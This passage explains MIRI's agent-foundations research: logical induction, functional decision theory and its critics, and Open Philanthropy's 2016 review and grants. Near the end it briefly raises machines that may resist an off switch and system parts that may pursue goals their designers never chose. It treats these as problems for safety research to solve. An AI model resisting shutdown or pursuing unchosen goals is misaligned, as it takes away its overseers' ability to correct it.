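Self-trust means that a logical inductor defers to its own later opinion. For example, if on day 100 it conditions on its day-1,000 probability for φ being above 90%, its probability for φ should be at least about 90%. Like the other properties, this holds only approximately, and only after enough time. The reasoner doesn't need to know what it will learn in between or be able to prove that its later self will be right. This is much closer to the trust that people have in their own future thinking than anything the Löbian obstacle allows a proof-based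 agent. However, self-trust covers only beliefs, and an agent also needs to trust how its successor will act on them.

### What the algorithm can't do

One of the other five properties can't be combined with those that the algorithm has. Sawin and Demski's theorem from the July 2013 workshop shows that a reasoner like this can't approach certainty about every true Π1 sentence. If the axioms don't prove a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it always ends up below $1, even if the sentence is true and every example of it checks out.

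The algorithm is also inefficient, and an agent that needs to know one fact before making a decision can't direct the algorithm's computation to that fact. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of the properties hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. A logical inductor will eventually assign the right probabilities to the digits of π, but nobody can say that this will happen within the lifetime of the universe. In a shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that it is hard to see how the algorithm arrives at any particular change in its beliefs.

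These are large gaps for a theory of reasoning with limited resources. Efficient traders have limited computing power, but the reasoner that sets the prices has to outdo all of them together, so it needs far more. The theory does describe well the relation between a reasoner and the patterns simple enough for it to find.

The paper leaves the two remaining properties unclear. The first is whether old evidence can count in favour of a theory that has only just been thought of. The second is whether a logical inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Decision theorists who later built agents on logical inductors needed an answer to the second question.

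Pallavi-Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) may offer another way to bet on mathematics, which they present as an alternative to logical induction. They start by distinguishing claims that would eventually be confirmed if true, such as "Bob will die", from claims that would eventually be refuted if false, such as "Bob is immortal". An ordinary prediction market can handle both kinds. Many mathematical sentences are of neither kind, including the Π2 sentences that caused trouble in July 2013, and it is less clear what a share in one of them should pay.

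### Where the idea came from

The workshops mainly identified problems and limits. The July 2013 meeting produced the theorem about Π1 and Π2 sentences, which ruled out one of the properties people had hoped for. The December meeting drew attention to statistical reasoning, and the Benford test later made that problem precise. Four of the Benford paper's six authors listed no affiliation with MIRI. The modified prior and the argument about trolling appeared on the forum.

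The criterion itself came from people at MIRI. *Logical Induction* lists the institute as the affiliation of all five authors, and MIRI's list has no meeting on logical uncertainty between the introductory workshops of 2015 and the paper's release. The paper also cites earlier work, including Hacking's proposal, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, Scott Aaronson's argument that a theory of logical uncertainty must take account of computing time, and a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on prediction markets that learn. It describes its results as an extension of the idea of learning markets to every sentence in a formal language.

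## Functional decision theory and the attempts to complete it

Logical inductors can assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, but it was unclear whether they gave sensible answers about what would follow from a false claim. Two papers from 2017 presented logical decision theory to philosophers without waiting for a solution to this problem. In March, MIRI announced one by Soares and Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois, which introduced functional decision theory (FDT). *The Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares defended FDT more fully in the other paper, which a philosophy journal rejected.

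### The definition

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes an agent that follows FDT as choosing the output of its decision algorithm that has "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, to explain what depends on an algorithm. If both are pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. But if both are adding 6288 and 1048, and that sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. They call this link between the displays subjunctive dependence.

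Suppose an agent has probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and observations x, and let V be the payoff. A causal agent takes the action a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

An FDT agent takes the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest unchanged. A causal agent applies it to her physical act, whereas an FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision function, which also changes any accurate prediction of that output.

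The two agents also treat evidence differently. The causal agent first rules out every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. The FDT agent uses her observation x only to identify which output she is choosing, which is her response to x. She may conclude that if she responded differently, she would probably never have observed x.

FDT is close to the timeless and updateless theories, and even MIRI's researchers disagree about how to distinguish them. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant separates the questions on which such theories differ, and the table follows his scheme.

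| Theory | What the agent chooses | Beliefs it judges by | How it imagines alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its own act | Updated | Surgery on a causal graph |
| Evidential | Its own act | Updated | Conditional probability |
| Timeless | The output of its computation | Updated | Surgery on a graph that includes computations |
| Updateless | A policy | Original | Left open |
| Functional | The output of its computation, or a policy | Original | Surgery in the 2017 papers; conditional probability also allowed |

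The timeless agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because it has updated on the coin landing tails, while an agent using FDT in its intended form pays. Demski would still count timeless theory as a version of FDT, but Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, says FDT's inventors meant the name for theories like Dai's. Dai declined to be a co-author, as Soares remembers it, partly because he disliked the emphasis on causal graphs. He hoped ordinary conditional probability would be enough once someone had a good theory of logical uncertainty.

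### The hitchhiker

FDT differs from both older theories on a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For her, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, paying only makes her poorer, so a causal agent refuses. An evidential agent refuses too, because she already knows that she is safe, and learning that she had paid would be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. If the driver misjudges one person in a hundred of either kind, the average results are:

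- An agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990.
- An agent who would refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

The FDT agent compares these two figures even after she has reached the city, and pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the $1,000,000. Most philosophers would take both boxes, yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, since one story involves a death and a debt of gratitude and the other involves only money.

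### Death in Damascus

The journal paper takes its title from a problem that is difficult only for causal decision theory. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He values survival at $1,000 and will survive only if he and Death are in different cities. Death chose his destination yesterday by perfectly predicting where the man would be.

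A causal agent who is sure he will stay in Damascus expects Death there. He would rather flee to Aleppo, because he thinks fleeing would not change where Death goes. Once he is sure he will flee, he expects Death in Aleppo and would rather stay. The causal theorist James Joyce has such an agent revise his beliefs until neither option looks better. If p is the probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1. The two are equal when p is 0.5005, where Joyce permits either choice. The agent may therefore pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo and die there. An FDT agent expects to meet Death in whichever city he chooses, so he stays in Damascus and saves the dollar.

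Arif Ahmed made the problem worse for the causal theory in 2014. In his version, fleeing is free, but for $1 the man can buy a truly random coin, whose outcome Death can't predict. If he uses it to choose the city, he has an even chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after the price of the coin. Without it he is certain to die. The causal agent still refuses the coin, because he treats Death's location as fixed and calculates that at least one of the two cities must be worth $500 or more, which is better than $499.

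An evidential agent buys the coin, but Levinstein and Soares use a different case to argue against evidential decision theory. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. She then sends him a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: he has no termites and will pay her $1,000 on reading it, or he has termites and won't pay. After getting the letter, the evidential agent pays, because paying is proof that he has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether he has them. If t is the probability of termites and the predictor never errs, a policy of paying costs an average of $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t), while a policy of refusing costs an average of only $1,000,000 × t. Causal and FDT agents both refuse to pay.

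### Philosophers at the workshops

Kenny Easwaran took part in the September 2013 workshop and helped prove a result about updateless agents while visiting MIRI the next year. Yudkowsky and Soares do not cite him, but they cite a 2015 personal conversation in which Joyce accepted that a rational agent may want to stop following causal decision theory in future problems. They also draw on Dai and on Drescher, who invented the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but the work they cite, from 2009 and 2006 respectively, predates the workshops.

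Ahmed co-hosted the 2015 Cambridge conference that MIRI helped to fund, but he had published the coin case the year before. Levinstein and Soares say that several collaborators developed the theory through largely unpublished dialogue. Some of it may well have happened at workshops, but there is no good evidence for crediting the theory to any particular workshop.

### The argument from success

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for accepting FDT. For example, an agent who follows it has no need to bind herself in advance, and would never pay to avoid learning something. But they think these points matter mainly because FDT agents end up with more of what they want. Their central argument has three premises:

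1. The right decision theory is the one whose followers tend to get the most utility in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand.
2. In fair problems, FDT agents do at least as well as causal and evidential agents, and often better.
3. FDT agents do not achieve this through a delusion about cause and effect. An accurate prediction really does depend on the function that the agent computes.

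Two philosophers have criticized the argument in detail. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for the journal that rejected it, recommended major revisions and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) to help explain why academics did not take the theory seriously, even though many LessWrong readers accepted it. Demski answered him point by point.

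### Judging acts or judging agents

The dispute about the first premise concerns what a decision theory should evaluate. Schwarz imagines a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that he will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is a good enough predictor, because blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the man is already being blackmailed and nothing he does now can prevent that.

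MacAskill's example is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the agent would take the right box. FDT still recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks that when an agent knows exactly what each action will bring, any acceptable theory must recommend the best one.

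Demski replies that the theory looks absurd only if one ignores how the agent came to face the bomb. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a one in 10²⁴ risk of death, and a policy of taking the right one costs $100 for certain. The left box is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than $10²⁶. In his view, complaining about the bomb is like losing a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds and concluding that the bet was a mistake. This defends the policy well but the act less well, because the gambler can't take back her bet, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

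One reader of the exchange thought one version of MacAskill's objection did work. If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would reason that if she is the simulation, her choice won't hurt her, and if she is real, she should avoid the bomb. An updateless agent can't be selfish in this way, because she values whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as herself. The reader thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice but not for a theory of how to build an AI.

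MacAskill prefers to apply causal decision theory separately to acts and to characters. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski answers that a causal agent who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would often choose something like FDT, while an FDT agent would choose FDT. His argument relies on the old demand for reflective consistency, which causal theorists such as Joyce reject.

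Schwarz would instead change what the agent wants. Under causal decision theory, a man proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse blackmail, and a prisoner who cares about her twin will cooperate. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks problems like that almost never arise.

### Who wins, and in which problems

The second premise depends on a definition of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't give precisely. They recognise that FDT would fail on a problem that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent, much as every modal decision theory fails on Fallenstein's "evil" problems. They want to exclude such problems but have no general rule that does. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can no longer affect.

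Schwarz also offers a case where he thinks FDT agents do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. A commenter objected that this leads to an infinite regress, since the grandfather must have reasoned the same way, and that FDT makes each generation more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he had not meant the father's choice to be certain, and that he saw no useful statistical sense in which the FDT agent did better.

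Demski tries to do without a definition of fairness. He treats a decision problem as a game for one player with known probabilities, and measures success by expected utility before the game begins. MacAskill objected that this measure would require an agent who used to prefer avocado sandwiches to choose avocado even after learning that she likes hummus better. Demski replies that the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer, so she takes the hummus. That meets the objection, but an updateless agent wins by definition on Demski's measure, because she chooses the policy with the highest expected utility before the game begins. A causal theorist who judges an act by what the agent knows when she acts has no reason to accept the measure.

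### Which predictions depend on the agent

The critics' strongest objections are to the third premise. MacAskill observes that a predictor needn't simulate anybody and may only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Her prediction then doesn't seem to depend on the agent's algorithm, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one didn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. Levinstein and Soares accept this result in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at the colour of the agent's eyes. Demski is less sure. He suggests that if some Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent with the same background who imagines choosing differently might have to imagine them choosing differently too.

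MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different functions if it means "negative". Functional decision theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem could then depend on how someone interprets the predictor's symbols. A process somewhere in the economy might also match the agent's algorithm under some interpretation, and she would then have to imagine that process changing too.

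Demski concedes that a good account must rule out such matches and that finding such an account is a major challenge, but he thinks people need one for other reasons. For example, anyone who believes that suffering consists in certain computations must also believe that there is a fact about which computations are taking place.

Later academic work treats FDT as a rival to the standard theories. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, cite FDT and cohesive decision theory as non-evidential views that recommend one-boxing. The argument continues mostly online. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post of June 2026, repeats the objections that FDT is too vague to apply and that its apparent recommendations are wrong. A reply on LessWrong claims that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers, many of them now working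 in industry, accept some version of FDT. Nine days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* described the debate as an impasse. Schwarz had predicted an impasse over blackmail, where he thought neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

### The missing account of counterfactuals

Accepting all three premises isn't enough to apply FDT. A function has only one output for a given input, so to evaluate a different output, the agent must consider what would be true if mathematics were different. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would update an agent's beliefs as if any given mathematical sentence were true, but they did not know how to define one. They instead assumed that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on her decision function.

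Drawing the graph is easy in Newcomb's problem, where whoever states the problem can specify the arrows. Pearl explained how to find a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for graphs that include mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Levinstein and Soares add that the theory needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, since a predictor may use only a rough approximation of the agent.

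Schwarz explains why the gap is hard to close. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT had recommended two boxes, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. Blocking these inferences means giving up ordinary probability theory, which requires an agent to be certain of whatever follows from what she is certain of. When the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, it is also unclear what else she should hold fixed, such as FDT's answers to all other problems. MacAskill concludes that, without an account of how to make such suppositions, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a decision theory.

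Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians already reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. But they can do so because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may be able to work out its own decision before making it. Demski admits that the problem would count decisively against FDT if any rival avoided it, but he argues that none does. He says that if the laws of physics are mathematical, a causal theorist who imagines a different act is also imagining a mathematical falsehood, and that an evidential agent faces the problem too once it can prove what it will do. One commenter rejected the point about physics, arguing that one can change the state of a physical system in a model without changing any mathematics.

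### Learning counterfactuals from earlier agents

After the discovery of logical induction, contributors to the forum tried to fill the gap with logical inductors. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, whose ideas came from Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and possibly others, proposes that an agent learn from similar agents that decided before it. The method works roughly as follows:

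1. For each action the agent could take, the traders place bets as if they knew that it would take that action.
2. The resulting prices give the agent a separate set of beliefs for each action. It takes the action with the best expected result.
3. The traders gain or lose only on the bets they placed for the action it actually took.
4. The next agent repeats the process, and traders who have predicted well have more influence.

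The agent relies on traders that have been right about the consequences of real decisions, so it never needs a theory of what would follow from a false statement. According to the post, though, the scheme probably has the same problem with spurious counterfactuals as proof-based agents.

This could happen when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the most influential traders predict that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing. The agent takes the $5. The traders' prediction about the $5 comes true, and their prediction about the $10 is never tested, so they lose nothing on it. The next agent relies on the same predictions and also takes the $5.

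Forcing the agent to explore at random would test such predictions, but it can mislead an agent whose behaviour others predict, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of the would-be security guard. Asymptotic decision theory came after an evidential theory that combined logical inductors with exploration, and treats an agent as a sequence of programs that consult better and better stages of an inductor. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* described it as a possible conceptual advance, but said that the existing version had several problems and that basic questions about its performance remained open.

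### An agent that knows too much

Another group of posts contained attempts to make a logical inductor updateless. An ordinary logical inductor is unsuitable because it keeps learning mathematics. *Universal Inductors* introduced a variant that starts without axioms. A user adds axioms by conditioning on them, and the variant has a proper probability distribution at every finite stage. The post suggested that this would make it a better tool for studying agents that are updateless about logic.

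*A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* describes what went wrong with a proposed two-part agent. One part proves mathematical facts, and the other chooses a policy for responding to those facts without access to them. For each possible policy, the second part calculates the expected payoff across all the worlds in which it would choose that policy, then picks the one with the highest payoff.

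The test is counterfactual mugging with a digit of π in place of the coin, so that Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is odd and may pay the $10,000 if it is even. To value paying, the agent must treat both results as possible. A universal inductor can't do this for long, even without the axioms of arithmetic. It gives higher probability to sequences with shorter descriptions, and a short program generates all the digits of π. A sequence that matches π for a million digits and then departs from it needs a longer description, so the inductor gives it a very low probability. If the digit is odd, the policy-choosing part in effect treats an even digit as impossible, so it gives no weight to the $10,000 and refuses to pay.

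According to the post, the problem called for uncertainty about the result of a calculation, but the inductor was instead uncertain about which mathematical theory it was in. Using an earlier stage of the inductor would restore some of the needed uncertainty, but that stage would be worse at working out which policy was best. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports that this version of the mugging made some researchers wonder whether an agent could be fully updateless. Partial updatelessness, in which an agent chooses a policy early and then follows it, still seemed possible.

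### What remained open in 2018

In *Embedded Agency*, first published in autumn 2018, Demski and Garrabrant presented decision theory as a collection of unsolved problems. They had no satisfactory account of what an agent should expect from an action it can prove it won't take. They also didn't know how an agent with limited computing power could be updateless about mathematics, or what updateless agents should do when they meet one another. In the later exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski reported broad agreement that an agent controls the behaviour of everything sufficiently similar to it. He said that updatelessness and the right kind of counterfactual were still debated, and he thought it reasonable to believe that updatelessness was "doomed".

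In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, which they claim solves part of the problem. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs at least one hypothesis that describes its world exactly, but an agent smaller than that world can't be expected to have one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

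To handle predictors, Kosoy and Appel add a fictional rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever contradicts a prediction. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes:

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 |

The worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. It never has to compute what would happen if its own program returned a different output.

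The trick works only if the agent gets a chance to contradict the prediction. Suppose a perfect driver predicts that Parfit's hitchhiker won't pay, and leaves her in the desert. Even if her policy is to pay, she never reaches the city to prove the driver wrong. Being left to die is then the worst case for both policies, so she has no reason to prefer paying. But suppose the driver has even a tiny chance of picking up a hitchhiker who is predicted to refuse. A hitchhiker who would pay then has some chance of contradicting the prediction and getting the infinite reward, and any such chance has infinite value. Her worst case is now that the driver predicts correctly and she loses $1,000, so she pays.

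## What reviewers and critics made of the work

Some people who assessed MIRI's mathematics asked whether the theorems were correct and new, some whether they advanced logic or decision theory, and some whether they would help make AI safe. A favorable answer to one question is little evidence of a favorable answer to the others. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding how much to give MIRI, asked a panel of experts all three questions.

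### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially noteworthy. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy also had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

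| Result | Outside reviewers | Readers for Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in the logic HOL (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 1 | 2 advisers |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 advisers |
| Prediction when answers arrive ever later (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor) | 2 | 2 advisers |
| Optimal predictors, an unfinished draft (Kosoy) | 2 | 2 advisers |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | 0 | Christiano and Dewey |

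The outside reviewers considered whether each paper was sound and new, how long another researcher would need to produce the same work, and what it added to the theory of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers concentrated on safety, then met Dewey and two of his colleagues for a day to compare impressions.

### Were the theorems correct, new and hard?

The HOL paper was the best received. Its outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), knew of no earlier system in which a general-purpose theorem prover could reason about a checker that reasons about another checker, and so on to any chosen depth. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people worldwide had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a program that updates itself,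 and they didn't seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

The paper on delayed answers received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main result, though they looked repairable, and thought an expert could reproduce the ideas in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could reproduce them in a day or two. One reviewer listed several earlier works on learning from delayed answers and said that two of them already allowed unlimited delays, while the other knew of no earlier paper that did.

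Soares had expected a lukewarm reception. In forecasts sent before the reviews and later published with his replies, he gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good outside review and the HOL paper a 10% chance. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found a serious technical flaw. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that the proof about delays was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

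Soares did have a good answer to one complaint. The reviewer who found the gaps had asked why the paper left out the simplest standard method, which averages the predictions of several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, a single fair coin toss determines a long run of identical outcomes, which the learner sees only when the run is over. After a run of heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has a far better record than one who always says "one half". The standard method therefore gives more weight to the first forecaster, even though the next toss is fair.

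### Did they advance logic or decision theory?

Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty and one was about reasoning about oneself, so none was about decision theory. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, and it preferred to avoid papers that its adviser Christiano had helped write. Soares had also suggested the paper on the grain of truth, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but it was not among the five. The review therefore did not cover most of the results that came out of the workshops.

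The outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed by the work on logical uncertainty. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* could not see why anyone should care about the particular properties the paper guarantees. The algorithm takes a doubly exponential number of steps, and anyone who has to stop it early probably can't tell how close its current answer is to the final one. Soares replied that earlier ideals of reasoning were not computable at all, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was an advance. He agreed with the other reviewer that the paper lacked natural examples.

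His main defence was that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was very interesting alone. He said logical induction came from trying to combine the first paper's method, which respected logical relations, with the second's, which learned frequencies. This is persuasive because MIRI soon published the combined theory, but the outside reviewers couldn't have known about it, since MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential.

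The most favourable verdict on the decision theory work came from Dewey (2017), who wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* that he was "pretty sure" MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers, and partly on the absence of good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill published detailed objections over the next two years, so the second reason no longer holds.

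Steinhardt had been much harsher a few years earlier, when he was a graduate student in machine learning. In an online argument after the July 2013 workshop, he said it was easy to prove new theorems about the decision theory of modal agents because MIRI had invented it and nobody else studied it. He compared this to making up mathematical objects and working out their properties, as he had done for fun in high school. He also thought MIRI had oversold Christiano's work on probability and truth. Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the work's importance, and that modal agents were a toy problem on which one should expect quick progress. He still considered updateless decision theory a clear step forward on "a very idiosyncratic problem".

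### Would real machines meet these obstacles?

More fundamentally, Steinhardt questioned the work's relevance. He argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem. He also argued that engineers prove useful facts about programs every day, although no method works for all programs, because they can choose programs that are easy to analyse. He thought a self-modifying machine could do the same by accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety, and saw no need for a new branch of logic.

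One of the April 2013 participants replied that this proposal was MIRI's starting point, and that it runs into the Löbian obstacle once the machine has to trust its successor's proofs. The machine's designers could not avoid the problem by inspecting each version in detail, because the millionth version might use principles that nobody understands.

The reply is right about the logic. Steinhardt then asked for a concrete case in which the obstacle would matter, and the participant could offer only toy models, since nobody could write down a generally intelligent machine. The participant expected a real one to need formal proofs, because ordinary human reasoning could not give enough confidence for billions of rewrites. Their underlying disagreement was about how future machines would work, which no theorem could settle. On the charge of neglecting the literature, the participant admitted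 that the July workshop had run into trouble because its attendees didn't know Gaifman's work well enough, but denied that this was a habit.

Open Philanthropy's advisers raised similar doubts in 2016. Two of them thought powerful systems would reason by rules of thumb or by probability, and so would probably never face the problem Fallenstein and Kumar were working on. Soares largely agreed that probabilistic reasoners might avoid it, but he argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either.

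An adviser's criticism of *Inductive Coherence* was harder to answer. The adviser argued that a system can fail to notice a mathematical pattern and still be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. But an inductively coherent system might be certain today of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which fixed a known tendency of a popular learning algorithm to overestimate how good its situation is. Soares also thought that was good research, but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

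Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and tentatively concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Deep learning has driven AI progress since then, which has strengthened this judgement more than the others.

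### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's replies

The dispute continued under the name highly reliable agent design. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this as finding designs for agents that reliably pursue a set of objectives, even in situations their programmers never imagined. Dewey summarised the case for it: people may be unable to correct a very capable system once it is running, even small design mistakes could be disastrous, and designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many such mistakes.

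Dewey accepted much of this, but he gave a mature version of the theory only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, even if there were little other safety research. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. His main example of one that hadn't helped was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. He also thought that good basic science would have attracted more AI researchers. In his view, MIRI's isolation from universities explained some of their indifference, but the reviewers had mostly understood the papers and still weren't excited.

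Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10% because he thought it more promising to have machines learn to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. One reader objected that Christiano's version of this approach seemed better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Dewey answered that he had found Christiano's arguments easier to understand than MIRI's, even though Christiano was almost alone in making them. He still wanted someone to keep working on the problems MIRI studied, and thought the institute was about the right size for that.

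Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. He thought most errors were less likely to end in catastrophe than to leave a careful team unable to build the system at all, or able to see that it was pursuing the wrong goals but not how to fix it. He worked on logical uncertainty because any machine that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and he hoped a good theory would be useful in the way that Bayesian probability is in machine learning.

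Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that the system develops for itself. The designers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, understood its tree search and training method, but not how its trained networks judged a position. Taylor argued that if designers don't know how to specify good reasoning, the most powerful reasoning will arise in the parts of the system they can't understand, where it may serve goals they never chose. A critic replied that those parts might be better at improving AI quickly, in which case a design that people fully understood would fall behind.

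### Deconfusion

In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly slipping into nonsense. Yudkowsky had described the same idea before the 2016 review, in an email that Soares published. He gave the example of people joking that they want an AI to have an off switch but wouldn't want to hold it. Progress begins, he argued, when someone turns the joke into the problem of designing a machine that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first solution failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because a student who knew about it would no longer build such a machine without noticing the danger.

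Yudkowsky expected the ideas in a safe AI to have very simple cores, and he expected reviewers to think they could have come up with them. He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around", so in his view a paper's difficulty was a poor measure of its worth.

Later defenders distinguished two hopes for the work. The modest one is that clearer concepts will help engineers predict, notice and fix failures, even without an exact theory. The ambitious one is that an exact theory will let people build an agent they understand. The modest hope is more plausible, but it is hard to test, since even a failed proposal can count as deconfusion. Dewey suggested a test using programs like AlphaGo, which estimates the result of a calculation too long to finish. A good theory of logical uncertainty might help researchers find how such a program could go wrong. If it did, that would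 answer much of his criticism.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy did not endorse the theorems, but it thought that its assessment might be wrong and that few other funders would support such unusual work. It also wanted to reward MIRI for drawing attention early to the problem of giving machines the right goals, and for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

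A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. It had never found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it gave a further $2,652,500 over two years for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

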